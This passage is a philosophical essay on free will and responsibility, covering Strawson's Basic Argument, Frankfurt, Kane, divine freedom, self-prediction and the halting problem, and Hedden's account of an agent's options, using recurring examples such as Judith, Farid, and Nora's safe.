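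Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer Watson. In 1988, Frankfurt compared identification with arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum and got consistent results could check it again, but she can reasonably stop because she has no reason to expect a different answer. In 1992, he added that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that nothing in her mind as a whole inclines her to change its condition. Identification is wholehearted when it leaves no such conflict about what she wants to move her.

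The arithmetic comparison seems to answer the charge that stopping is arbitrary, at least for people who have looked for a conflict. Satisfaction is a weaker answer, since a person might have no inclination to change because she is exhausted. Another objection, which Peeters reports, comes from David Velleman, who compared identification to repression and argued that someone who imagines herself as consisting only of the motives she likes is deceiving herself. If Judith still resents finding crumbs on the back seat, the resentment is hers even if she disowns it.

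If these difficulties have answers, Frankfurt can stop the regress of endorsements, because Judith can reach a point where she has no further doubts about what she wants. But Strawson's regress concerns how she came to be someone who has no doubts. Frankfurt can only reply that this history doesn't matter, and that what counts is her present effort to manage herself. That is quite plausible for Judith, but less so for someone whose wholehearted desires another person deliberately installed, a problem that belongs with the case of an arranged choice.

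Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, thinks that the condition missing from theories like Frankfurt's is sanity, not self-creation. By sanity she means the ability to know the facts and to know right from wrong. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father, takes on his values and as an adult sends people to the torture chambers on a whim. He does what he wants and wholly approves of wanting it. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his values.

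Judith got her values from other people too, so if she is responsible and JoJo is not, the difference can't be that she created herself. It may be that she could recognise that her aunt had done something good and correct herself by it. Her cousin presumably had the same ability and didn't use it.

It is uncertain how much the example supports this. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested people's intuitions about JoJo, which did not seem to match Wolf's. According to Hartman, they argue that most people think JoJo is less blameworthy, but still somewhat blameworthy. Strawson could also say that Judith is only luckier than JoJo, since she didn't choose to be sane. Wolf would have to agree that it was luck but deny that such luck matters.

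### Whether responsibility has to begin with a choice

Robert Kane tries to give people a larger part in making themselves. He thinks some of our choices form our characters, and that we make these self-forming choices when we are torn. Suppose Judith's neighbour asks to borrow her car on the Saturday she had hoped to drive to the coast. She wants both to help and to go, and she makes an effort to do what she thinks she should. For Kane, the outcome of that effort is not determined. Her character explains why she is considering both options, but it doesn't fully explain which one she chooses. Either way, she acts from a motive of her own, and the choice helps shape her later character. She can then be responsible for later acts that follow from her character without a struggle, because she helped to form it.

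Strawson objects that if the effort could have gone either way, Judith is merely lucky that it went well. If two Judiths with identical pasts make identical efforts, and one lends the car while the other drives to the coast, nothing about either woman before the choice explains the difference. Yudkowsky (2008) goes further in *Thou Art Physics*, arguing that control requires determinism, at least over the parts of the world a person controls, because nobody could plan or carry out anything amid chaos. Kane can reply that each woman was trying to do what she did and had a reason for it, which isn't true of someone whose arm twitches. That seems right, but it shows only that both acts were intentional, not how the lack of determination makes either woman more responsible.

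Strawson takes Kane to accept that we must be responsible for our characters before we can be responsible for our acts. Hartman calls this reading highly dubious, because Kane denies that responsibility for every free act has to trace back to an earlier free act. If Hartman is right, Kane rejects step 2 for some choices, and responsibility starts with self-forming choices. But those choices aren't self-creation in Strawson's sense. Cushing similarly argues that what Kane defends isn't really self-creation, and adds that self-creation isn't worth seeking.

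Hartman thinks responsibility can begin without any self-creation. A child who has just become able to understand and respond to reasons is slightly responsible for what she does. As such acts accumulate, she becomes partly responsible for her character, which makes her more responsible for her next acts, until she is fully responsible. If Judith, at seven, gave half her sandwich to a girl who had none, she might deserve a little credit even though her parents had taught her to share.

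Strawson would say that even this little credit rests on traits she didn't choose. Hartman replies that Strawson's only argument for step 2 is that it belongs to common sense, where opinions conflict. People often praise someone who helps a beggar more than someone who ignores him, even if upbringing explains the whole difference between them. Yet they also tend to think that nobody deserves praise or blame for what she can't control. Hartman suspects that people find step 2 attractive because they think of terrible childhoods like JoJo's and then generalise to every unchosen trait. But some unchosen traits, such as the ability to understand reasons, make responsible action possible.

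Strawson reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years. This is some evidence that people find it convincing, but the students had just heard it from a teacher who believed it, so it is little evidence of what they thought beforehand.

John Martin Fischer replies that responsibility does not require total control. As Hartman explains it, a person has total control over an act only if she controls every factor without which the act would not have happened. To have total control over lending her car, Judith would need control over whether a meteorite destroyed the earth that morning, and nobody thinks that responsibility requires this.

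Michael Istvan answers that the Basic Argument requires only that Judith be responsible for the part of her mind that explains her action, and the absence of a meteorite is no part of her mind. This seems correct, so the meteorite example doesn't refute Strawson. But it does show that an act can depend on something outside a person's control and still be hers, so Strawson has to explain why Judith's unchosen values are different from the absence of a meteorite. He can say that her values explain why she lent the car and the absence of a meteorite doesn't. Fischer can say that those same values make the act hers. Neither answer seems decisive to me, and the dispute probably depends mainly on this point.

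### Whether an action has one true source

Yudkowsky rejects the search for an ultimate source. In his example, a man hesitates in front of a burning orphanage, then runs in to rescue a toddler. He wouldn't have done so if his parents hadn't taught him to help others. Yudkowsky argues that events have long causal histories and no single true cause, so it doesn't follow that the parents really made the decision. The man's decision, his upbringing and natural selection all caused him to run in, and these explanations are compatible.

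He also argues that a person's present state "screens off" his past. If the man's parents had raised him differently, but he had still arrived outside the orphanage with exactly the same brain, he would have done the same thing. His parents affected what he did only by affecting what he was like, and they never weighed up this fire and these children, whereas he did.

Yudkowsky also argues, less convincingly, that if the man's parents had not raised him to be good, a different person would have been standing there. Judith's case counts against this, at least for moderate changes. When she resolved to become more generous, she expected to be the one being generous in the spring. If a change of that size had replaced her with somebody else, she could not have succeeded.

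The other arguments do show that Judith's upbringing doesn't compete with her as the cause of what she does. But Strawson can accept that Judith's decision caused her to lend the car, that her values caused the decision and that her parents helped to cause her values, and still say that she isn't ultimately responsible for any of it. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could have the control that ultimate responsibility would require, which he compares to that of a novelist who writes her own life into existence without that life having influenced her. He thinks the feeling of choosing freely never gave us evidence of such control. The feeling arises when someone believes she could carry out any of several actions, doesn't yet know which she will choose, and is judging their consequences by her own emotions and morals.

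### Freedom without ultimate responsibility

If the Basic Argument is sound, nobody has ultimate responsibility, but people may still be free in weaker senses. Whether the neighbour gets to the hospital on Saturday still depends on what Judith decides, so she has freedom as control. She would also have kept the car if she had chosen to, so she has alternatives on the conditional reading. The argument counts against only one version of freedom as sourcehood, which requires the source of an act to be the source of itself too.

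Strawson accepts that people can have the kind of responsibility compatibilists describe, even if factors outside their control determined everything about them. But he thinks this isn't what most people mean by moral responsibility, and that many compatibilists dismiss the stronger idea too quickly. In the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he said that ultimate responsibility can be proved impossible with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept this himself.

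Jennan Ismael, a philosopher of physics, describes a weaker freedom in *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), and Evans (2024) summarises her account in *Architects of Our Own Experience*. Some living things, which Ismael calls self-governing, can represent their situation and deliberate about it, so their surroundings no longer trigger their behaviour directly. She argues that the laws of nature are regular patterns to which these creatures' own actions contribute, not "iron rails" that force them along.

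Ismael offers this account mainly as an answer to the Consequence Argument and sets moral responsibility aside, so it doesn't refute Strawson, whose argument applies whether or not determinism is true. Ismael's account can still be true if Strawson is right, because a creature can govern itself without having chosen the values it governs itself by. Evans adds that human freedom is most fully developed when people deliberately change how their own minds work. Judith did this over the winter by practising giving until it became a habit.

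## An agent that knows in advance what it will decide

The self-governing creatures in Ismael's account deliberate about what to do, and people usually deliberate when they don't know what they will decide. An agent that always knew what it would decide might have nothing to deliberate about. More knowledge would then make it less free, at least if freedom includes making up one's own mind.

Farid is playing draughts with his six-year-old daughter, Leila. She cried when she lost last week, and he is wondering whether to let her win tonight. If he already knew that he would let her win, there would seem to be nothing left for him to wonder about. An all-knowing being would be in that position with everything it does. So would a computer that could predict every decision, including its own, although such a computer has been proved impossible.

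### Deliberating about what one already knows

In 1964, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about what he already knows he will do. He also used deliberation to argue against determinism. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, gives the steps:

1. People can deliberate about whether they will do something.
2. If it is possible to know beforehand what they will do, they cannot deliberate about whether they will do it.
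3. If determinism is true, it is possible to know beforehand what they will do.
4. So determinism is false.

Step 2 concerns possible knowledge, a much weaker condition than actual knowledge. Suppose a neuroscientist could work out from a scan of Farid's brain that he will let Leila win. Farid hasn't seen the scan, so he can still weigh her tears against the risk that she will notice. Taylor might mean that Farid himself could know, but then step 3 is doubtful, because determinism doesn't guarantee that people can find out what they will do.

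Tomis Kapitan discusses a related idea, which he finds in Taylor and others, that anyone who deliberates has to presuppose that some of his choices are undetermined. Even if Farid has to assume this while he deliberates, his assumption could be false.

The claim about actual knowledge has more force against an all-knowing being. Richard La Croix argued that a being that foreknew every event could not make decisions, have free will or act except from necessity. Kapitan's *Can God Make Up His Mind?* (1984) took up La Croix's argument and also applied the claim about deliberation to God. In these arguments, the knower is also the agent. Theological fatalism, by contrast, is the thesis that infallible foreknowledge of a human act makes the act necessary and therefore unfree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Foreknowledge and Free Will*).

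Bruce Reichenbach replied in *Omniscience and deliberation* (1984) that if foreknowledge rules out deliberation, God can't deliberate, but it doesn't follow that God can't act intentionally. People often act intentionally without deliberating. When Farid fetches the board from the cupboard, he does it on purpose, even though he hasn't considered leaving it there. Descartes would have been content with this result, since he didn't think freedom required deliberation.

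Foreknowledge might also come from an intention. If Farid made up his mind on Saturday, he knows on Sunday what he will do because he has already decided. An all-knowing being could know its future acts in the same way, although it could never have been undecided. It would lack the experience of making up its mind, but what happened would still depend on its will. So foreknowledge alone doesn't seem to threaten freedom as control or as sourcehood.

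### A being that always sees the best option

The threat to freedom understood as having alternatives is more serious. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, considers a God who exists necessarily and is necessarily all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He asks whether this God could have created a different world, or no world at all. In this debate, a possible world is a complete way things could be.

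Suppose, as Leibniz thought, that one possible world is better than all the others. God knows which one it is and can create it. Rowe argues that a perfectly good being could not knowingly do less good than it can, so God must create the best world and is not free to create a lesser one or none. He adds that we would have no reason to thank God for creating it.

God has no alternatives here because he is both all-knowing and perfectly good. An all-knowing being that didn't care about goodness could create any world it liked, and a perfectly good being that didn't know which world was best might create a lesser one by mistake.

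Robert Adams argued that God could create a less than perfect world without wronging anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, he imagined a world whose creatures would not have existed in the best world, have lives worth living, and are as happy as they would be in any other world. None of them could complain that God should have created something better. Adams compared God to a man who breeds goldfish when he could have bred more excellent animals, such as cats or dogs. Rowe replies that this shows at most that God has no duty to create the best world. A perfect being might still be unable to choose anything less.

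Another reply is that there may be no best world, because God could improve on any world he created. A perfectly good being would then seem to have many options, and nobody could reasonably blame it for picking a very good one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Can God Be Free?* calls this the natural response. But Rowe rejects it because of what he calls Principle B, which holds that if an all-knowing creator could have made a better world than the one it made, some other possible being would be morally superior to it.

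If for every world there is a better one, Principle B applies to any creator. No creator could then be perfectly good, since by definition nothing could be morally better than a perfectly good being. So for Rowe, the lack of a best world makes a perfect creator impossible rather than giving it more freedom.

Norman Kretzmann objected that God isn't at fault for failing to do something logically impossible, such as creating the best world when there isn't one. Rowe agrees, but points out that whichever world God creates, he could have created a better one, so he has still failed to do something possible.

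Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder tried to refute Principle B with a story about all-powerful creators. They number the good worlds from 1 up, from worst to best. Jove would accept any good world, so he uses a randomizing device to select one, and gets world 777. Juno does the same and gets world 999. Her world is better only because of luck, so she isn't a better being than Jove.

Rowe adds details to the Howard-Snyders' third creator, Thor. Thor refuses to create any of worlds 1 to 800 while he could create a better one. He picks at random from the rest and gets world 888. Rowe thinks that Thor is morally better than Jove because he has a higher standard, and that someone else could always have a higher standard than Thor. The Howard-Snyders ask what principle Thor could be following. A rule against creating a world whenever a better one is available would stop him from creating anything.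 Rowe answers that Jove and Thor can both follow the rule of creating nothing below the level they find acceptable, and differ only over that level.

Thor's cut-off is arbitrary, but an arbitrary standard can still reveal something about character. If two people had bank accounts that never ran out, and one would give a stranger at least a penny and the other at least a thousand pounds, the second would seem more generous. But it would be odd to call her imperfect merely because she could have given more, since that would be true of every possible donor. The case for Principle B depends on whether a shortcoming that no possible agent could avoid counts as an imperfection.

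If Principle B is false, Jove has alternatives, but only because his reasons don't settle which world to create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar situation in which several worlds are equally good, or good in ways that can't be compared, and no world is better than any of them. Richard Swinburne thinks God can choose freely between two equally good actions. An agent who knew everything would still be indifferent in this way, although Descartes blamed indifference on ignorance.

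### Acting from one's own nature

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary writers on divine freedom deny that God always needs alternatives to be free. Some think God is free because nothing outside him constrains him, and others because he responds perfectly to reasons. Evan Fales calls God's freedom a "limiting case", since God never chooses badly through ignorance, poor reasoning or temptation. *It Could Not Have Been Otherwise* (Daeley 2017) defends "divine source compatibilism", which allows an act to be both free and necessary. This view is close to Spinoza's free necessity, although Spinoza's God does not survey possible worlds and pick the best.

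Wes Morriston thinks that acting from one's own nature isn't enough for freedom. He imagines a finite person, Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence without any cause and whose nature prevents her from ever choosing anything except what reason and morality require. Nothing outside Bonnie made her this way, but Morriston thinks she is plainly not free, because her nature, rather than Bonnie herself, is responsible for her good behaviour.

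Thomas Talbott replies that a person's essence, the properties she could not exist without, is an abstract object. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so Bonnie's essence can't force her to behave well. This reply is weak, since Morriston can still object, without treating the essence as a cause, that Bonnie can't choose badly and had no say in that.

Thomas Morris and Christopher Menzel suggest that God causes his own nature. Morriston answers that God would already need a nature that enabled him to do so, which is the same problem Strawson finds with self-creation.

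Morriston's example also bears on whether freedom requires an unbounded mind. If Bonnie is free because she sees what is right and does it, a finite agent can be free. If she is unfree because she never chose her nature, God is unfree too, despite his unlimited knowledge. A defender of divine freedom could reply that Bonnie's nature is an accident while God's is necessary, but that necessity gives God no more choice about his nature than Bonnie has about hers.

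### Predicting and deciding

Finite people can sometimes predict their own choices too. Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that a person can't coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what he will do. If this applies to probabilities as well as certainties, Farid can't coherently think it ninety per cent likely that he will let Leila win while he is still deciding whether to.

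*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether you will lose from deciding whether to lose. Farid could predict whether he will lose from evidence, such as how tired he is and how much Leila has improved. To decide whether to lose, he needs reasons for acting, such as what another defeat would do to her interest in the game. His wife can predict what he will do as well as he can, or better, but she can't make his decision for him.

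One argument for Levi's thesis concerns betting. If Farid thinks there is a ninety per cent chance of rain, he can use that figure to decide which bets on rain to accept, because his bets don't affect the weather. But if he bets that he will let Leila win, he gives himself a new reason to let her win, because he would win money by doing so. The figure he started with is then no longer much use for deciding whether to bet.

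Wlodek Rabinowicz challenged the thesis in 2002. According to Levi, who was replying to him, Rabinowicz argued that nobody had made a compelling case for it, and that even if it were true, it would matter less to theories of rational choice than some of its supporters claimed.

There are good reasons to agree with Rabinowicz. The betting argument shows that a bet can change the probability of a choice, but the choice could still have had a probability before the bet was offered. People also use predictions of their own choices when they plan. Suppose Farid has faced this decision ten times and let Leila win nine times. He can buy ice cream for a celebration on the way home and still wonder whether it is time to stop letting her win. His record might help him decide, if it made him realise that she has never learned to lose.

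A prediction causes trouble when someone lets it replace the decision. If Farid became certain that he would let Leila win, he might stop considering whether he should, and then lose on purpose only because he expected to. (The five-and-ten problem, in which a program reasons about its own choice, involves a similar difficulty.) But the trouble comes from treating the prediction as a reason to act, and people can predict their own choices without doing that.

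### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose Farid's wife tells him that he is going to let Leila win. He might be annoyed enough to play properly. If she expects this and changes her prediction, he can react to the new one. She can avoid the problem by sealing her prediction in an envelope, but Farid couldn't keep his own prediction secret from himself.

In 1950, Karl Popper suggested that paradoxes like those in Kurt Gödel's work on logic could prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour. In 1960, Donald MacKay argued that free choices have a kind of logical indeterminacy. Lloyd (2013) offers a proof in *A Turing test for free will* that he thinks makes both suggestions precise. However, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) report in *Uncomputability and free will* that MacKay denied any connection with Gödel's theorem or with computability.

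Lloyd's proof adapts Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Nayakar and Srikanth give a version that is easy to follow. Suppose there were a program *P* that could predict any program's answer to any yes-or-no question, and that always finished and was always right. We could use *P* to build a contrary program, *R*:

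1. *R* receives the description of some program.
2. *R* uses *P* to predict what that program will answer when it receives its own description.
3. *R* gives the opposite answer.

When *R* is given its own description, it answers no if *P* predicts that it will answer yes, and yes if *P* predicts no. Either way *P* is wrong about *R*, so no prediction program can always finish and always be right. A real *P* could avoid the error only by never finishing, and then *R* would never answer either.

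The proof doesn't require chance. Every step *R* takes follows from the one before, and Lloyd's result holds for deterministic, probabilistic and quantum computers. He adds that a method that may sometimes be wrong can't avoid failure altogether, although better methods can fail less often.

Since this proof assumes no limit on time or memory, a larger or faster computer would have the same limitation. Lloyd applies the result to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the exact state of the universe and calculates its future from the laws of physics. If the demon is part of the universe, it can't predict all its own actions.

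Nayakar and Srikanth consider a stronger predictor, an oracle machine, which has a black box that solves the halting problem for ordinary computers in one step. It could predict what ordinary programs do, but it couldn't solve the halting problem for oracle machines like itself. A still stronger machine could, but it couldn't solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind. An all-knowing God could escape this limit only if he knew, without computing it, what he was going to do.

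The proof shows that no single method can predict every program, but not that any particular agent does something a program couldn't do. *R* itself would be an ordinary program if *P* were one. The proof therefore doesn't support Nayakar and Srikanth's conclusion that free will requires something outside physics, which no computer could simulate.

### The time-limited version

Real decisions usually have deadlines. When Ruth was considering the hospital job, silence at noon on Friday would have counted as a refusal. Lloyd gives his deciders a similar rule, under which failing to answer within a certain number of steps counts as a no. One can then always predict a decider by running it for the permitted number of steps and seeing what it does. The remaining question is whether a general method could be quicker.

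Lloyd's answer uses a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Imagine an endless table with a row for every decider and a column for every question. The top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, reads yes, no, yes. A contrary decider reverses these answers to no, yes, no, so it disagrees with Decider 1 on question 1, with Decider 2 on question 2, and so on.

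Now suppose a general method could work out any entry within the time limit. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider could use the method to find the entry on the diagonal and reverse it, all within the limit. The table has a row for every decider that can answer within the limit, so the contrary decider must have one. If it were in row 900, its answer to question 900 would have to be the opposite of its own answer. This is impossible, so any general method must sometimes take longer than the limit.

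Lloyd writes *T* for the permitted number of steps, which grows with the length of the descriptions of the decider and the question. He reports that the contrary decider's answers can be computed in a number of steps at most proportional to *T*². If *T* is a million, that is about a trillion steps, ignoring the constant factor. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish a million steps in a thousandth of a second and a trillion in about seventeen minutes.

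The same reasoning applies to a decider that can simulate any other decider, including itself. If we ask it what it will decide, it must sometimes take longer to answer than it would take to decide. Lloyd thinks this explains the experience of not knowing what we will choose until we have thought it through.

Lloyd also makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must do at least as much work as the decider. The theorem shows only that every general method must be slow for some decisions. There may still be shortcuts for particular deciders or for most everyday choices. In Lloyd's own example, he and his wife had lunch for years at a restaurant called Josie's in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that he might order anything. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew that he would.

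### Whether unpredictable agents are free

Lloyd's theorem measures time in computational steps, not seconds. Someone with a computer that ran a thousand times faster than Farid's brain could therefore simulate his decision in full before he finished making it. Farid would still deliberate exactly as he would have otherwise. If unpredictability made him free, he could lose his freedom because somebody in another city had bought a faster computer, which is hard to believe.

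Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might predict a person's decision before that person knew what it would be. He is mainly trying to explain why people believe they have free will. He proposes a test of four questions to ask yourself: whether you make decisions, whether you make them by a process a computer could simulate, whether you can at least partly simulate yourself and other deciders, and whether you can predict your own decisions. If you answer yes to the first three and no to the last, you are likely to believe that you have free will.

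A thermostat makes decisions in Lloyd's broad sense, since it senses the temperature and turns the heating on or off. But it has only two internal states, is easy to predict and can't simulate itself. A phone's operating system meets his conditions much better, and Lloyd says it doesn't have to be conscious to meet them. He also points out that a device built to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions would be cheating.

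The thermostat's lack of freedom seems better explained by its inability to understand reasons than by its predictability. Without that understanding, being hard to predict wouldn't make it free either. The contrary program *R* would defeat a predictor, but nobody would call it free, because all it does is reverse an answer.

A predictable person can still be free. Nayakar and Srikanth describe a saint who could give in to his worse impulses but always freely chooses the good. In their model, a number α between 0 and 1 measures how far a person's choices follow his understanding of what he should do rather than his impulses. The saint, with an α of 1, is completely predictable, and so is someone with an α of 0, whose impulses always win. A "conscientious criminal" with an α of 0.5 does the right thing half the time when understanding and impulse conflict, so he is the hardest of the three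 to predict, although less free than the saint. We can accept this point about predictability without accepting their view that the mind is partly outside physics.

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, disagree with Lloyd even about the feeling of freedom. They describe a Conscious Turing Machine, a model of a mind in which many processors compete to put a small piece of information on a shared stage. The winning piece is sent to all the processors, and the machine is then conscious of it. When the machine has to choose a chess move, for example, one processor may suggest a move and others may respond with its likely consequences. Blum and Blum think the feeling of free will comes from the machine's knowledge that it has options and must keep thinking to choose one, not from its inability to predict the result.

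Their explanation seems better than Lloyd's. Farid can't predict when he will next sneeze, but he doesn't feel that he is choosing when to do it. He does feel that he is choosing how to play against Leila, even though his record makes his play fairly easy to predict.

Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, so they conclude that nothing has it. Yet they also say that a deterministic robot can rightly believe in its own free will. The robot can rightly believe that it has several options, that it is evaluating them and that the decision comes from its own thinking, but it would be wrong to believe that it could violate physics. Blum and Blum call choosing this way the "exercise" of free will, while many compatibilists would call it free will. Blum and Blum's definition is also stricter than most libertarians need. Kane, for example, requires some undetermined choices,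 but not that anyone break a law of physics.

### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, agree that speed of prediction is the wrong focus. They trace the emphasis on shortcuts to Lloyd and to Stephen Wolfram, who suggested that human behaviour may be computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can predict it without simulating it in full detail. Selmer Bringsjord objected that this explains at most why our wills appear free, and doesn't show that they are.

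Krumm and Müller imagine a cook, John Smith, who decides each morning what to have for breakfast. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. In their scenario, physics is deterministic, and scientists scanned John and his apartment the night before. They put the data and a computer in a safe, and the computer correctly works out what he will make. If it finishes before breakfast, they can tell John that they knew about the omelette before he had even thought of his wife. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe and tell him that the result depended only on the state of his apartment the night before, and that his thoughts that morning therefore made no difference.

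The timing shouldn't affect whether John was free. Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the computer had to represent John's memory of his wife to get the right answer. If it could reach that answer by unrelated means, John might reasonably worry that his thoughts didn't matter. If every successful simulation has to include something corresponding to those thoughts, they argue, we can call John the source of his breakfast, provided that we identify him with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings rather than the matter in his brain. The safe would then have contained another representation of John. They call being a source in this sense computational sourcehood.

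A universal Turing machine is a computer that can reproduce the output of any other computer. One conjecture is that it usually has to do so by simulating the other computer step by step. Standard textbook designs work this way. They keep a record of the other computer's state and update it after each step, so anyone who knows the design can read off what the other computer is doing.

Not every program needs such treatment. A program could calculate an enormous prime number, ignore the result and always stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once, skipping the calculation. We can make infinitely many such exceptions by adding parts that do nothing to the program. Krumm and Müller therefore weaken the conjecture to cover only a large and varied set of programs.

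Defining what it means for one computer to contain a simulation of another is harder. We need a rule for translating the state of the computer in the safe into the state of John's mind. If we accept any rule that a computer can follow, the safe could contain nothing but a clock and a copy of the scan data. The rule could read the number of ticks and calculate from the data what John would be thinking after that many steps. The clock would then count as simulating John, although the rule did all the computing. Allowing only fast rules doesn't solve this, because the clock can make one mark for every tick, and a rule that reads all the marks has time to simulate one step for each.

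Allowing only simple rules creates the opposite problem. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates John step by step but encrypts nearly everything it isn't using at that moment. No simple rule could then recover his thoughts from the machine's memory, even though the machine is computing them. They argue this informally and don't claim a full proof.

In Krumm and Müller's final version, the rule has to preserve structure, meaning that a small change in John's state should correspond to a small change in the state of the computer simulating him. The clock fails because two very similar states of mind may correspond to very different numbers of ticks. But Krumm and Müller haven't found a satisfactory general definition of a small change, and they leave the conjecture unproved.

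Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that computational sourcehood is enough for freedom. If the property is as common as they suspect, many programs that nobody considers free would have it. The conjecture also concerns machines that can reproduce a program's output for every input. A neighbour who knows that John makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary can predict one breakfast without simulating him, and her success wouldn't show that his memories made no difference.

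Perhaps we can answer the worry about the safe without such a difficult conjecture. The scientists are wrong to tell John that his thoughts had no effect. The state of his apartment the previous night led to the omelette by leading him to think of his wife, and if he hadn't thought of her, he would probably have made something else.

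## A safe whose combination the agent does not know

John Smith's breakfast depended on his thoughts, and he knew how to make what he chose. Sometimes an outcome depends on what a person does, but she doesn't know which of her possible actions would bring it about.

Nora's father died without telling anyone the combination of the safe in the back room of his hardware shop. The combination is three numbers, each from 0 to 99. Nora can turn the dial to any three numbers she likes, and one sequence, 31-7-64, would open the door. There are one million possible combinations. At five seconds each, trying them all would take about 58 days without sleep. If the lock used four numbers, it would take nearly sixteen years.

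In principle, Nora could open either lock by trying every possibility, but in practice one is vastly harder to open than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a field of computer science that makes the same kind of comparison between problems. A computer could eventually solve any of them, but some appear to be far harder than others.

Whether the safe opens this afternoon depends counterfactually on what Nora dials, so in the narrow sense she controls whether it opens. But she can't use this control because she doesn't know which of the million settings is right. This makes it unclear whether "open the safe" belongs in her decision space today.

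### Three ways to list her options

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if she takes that option. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that we can calculate an expected utility for anything, including that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That would be very valuable, but nobody can bring it about now. We therefore need to know what an agent's options are before we can say what she ought to do.

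Hedden is interested in what a person ought to do given her beliefs. If your friend has a headache and you give her what you have good reason to think are painkillers, you have done what you ought to do in this sense, even if the pills turn out to be rat poison.

Suppose first that Nora's options are the bodily movements she can make, under any true description. Dialling 31-7-64 is one of these movements and would open the safe, so opening the safe is one of her options, and the best one. She therefore ought to open it, but she has no way of following this advice.

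Hedden's own example is a hiker called Jane, who reaches a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to wade across, which would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not crossing. The expected utility of crossing covers only the outcomes in which she gets across, so it leaves out the danger of trying and failing. In the same way, the expected utility of opening the safe leaves out the 999,999 combinations that don't work.

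We can repair this answer by describing each movement in terms Nora could be sure of. Her options are then to dial 31-7-64, to dial 31-7-65 and so on, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats a similar case the same way. If a man isn't certain that a button is a light switch, Schwarz says, we shouldn't count turning on the light by pressing the button as one of his options, because doing so would ignore what happens if the button does something else.

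Schwarz also says that Hedden was wrong to attribute the broader definition of options to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. Hedden quotes a line that supports this complaint, in which Jeffrey wrote that, roughly, an option is a sentence the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". Nora can be sure of dialling 31-7-64 if she wants to, but she can't be sure of opening the safe.

A second answer is that Nora's options are the things she can do knowingly. In one sense, she does know that she can open the safe, because she knows that some combination works and that she can dial it. But she doesn't know which combination it is. If we require her to know a way of doing something, opening the safe isn't among her options today.

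Hedden also objects to this answer. Nora might find a slip of paper in her father's wallet with 31-7-64 on it. In another town, a woman with exactly the same beliefs and desires might find an identical slip, but her father changed the combination last year. Nora would know how to open her safe, while her double would only think she did. On the second answer, only Nora would have the option of opening a safe, although neither could tell which of the two women she was. Hedden thinks people in the same state of mind must have the same options, since otherwise they couldn't use a list of their options to guide what they do. Counting whatever a person believes she can do as an option would give the two women the same options, but then Nora's double ought to do something impossible.

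Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. Philosophers disagree about which decisions those are. According to Michael Bratman, you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would be ineffective. Without the slip, Nora expects the door to still be closed tonight however long she guesses, so she can't decide to open it today. She can decide to try a few numbers, or to ring a locksmith, who would come tomorrow. With the slip, she and her double can both decide to open their safes, and the difference between them appears only when they pull the handle.

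Hedden's account also deals with a puzzle about long projects. Suppose there were no locksmith. If Nora dialled for twelve hours a day, she would be certain to finish in under four months, and finding the combination would be worth the trouble. But she expects to give up within a week, which would be worse than never starting. So it seems both that she ought to start and finish and that she ought not to start. Hedden discusses a professor who has to accept or decline an invitation to write an article, and who believes she would never write it if she accepted. He argues that there is no real conflict, because a person who expects to give up either can't decide to start and finish or would gain nothing by deciding to. Nora ought to decide not to start. We can still criticise her for lacking the ability to persevere, but not for her decision.

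The account is less convincing when something outside a person interferes with her decisions. Hedden considers a demon, borrowed from Frankfurt, who will strike a person down if she is about to make a certain decision. Two people could have the same beliefs and desires but different options, because the demon watches only one of them. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in the demon's power. But then whether those demands apply to her depends on something she can't detect, which is the kind of dependence he was trying to avoid.

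Hedden's list is also a poor guide to freedom, though he didn't design it to be one. A prisoner who doesn't know that her cell is locked can decide to walk out, just as a hotel guest can. We should look at the decisions open to Nora to judge whether she is being sensible, but what she can knowingly do seems a better guide to how free she is, since that depends on the lock as well as on her beliefs. By that standard, "open the safe" isn't in her decision space until somebody finds the slip.

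### "Could" as a label in a search

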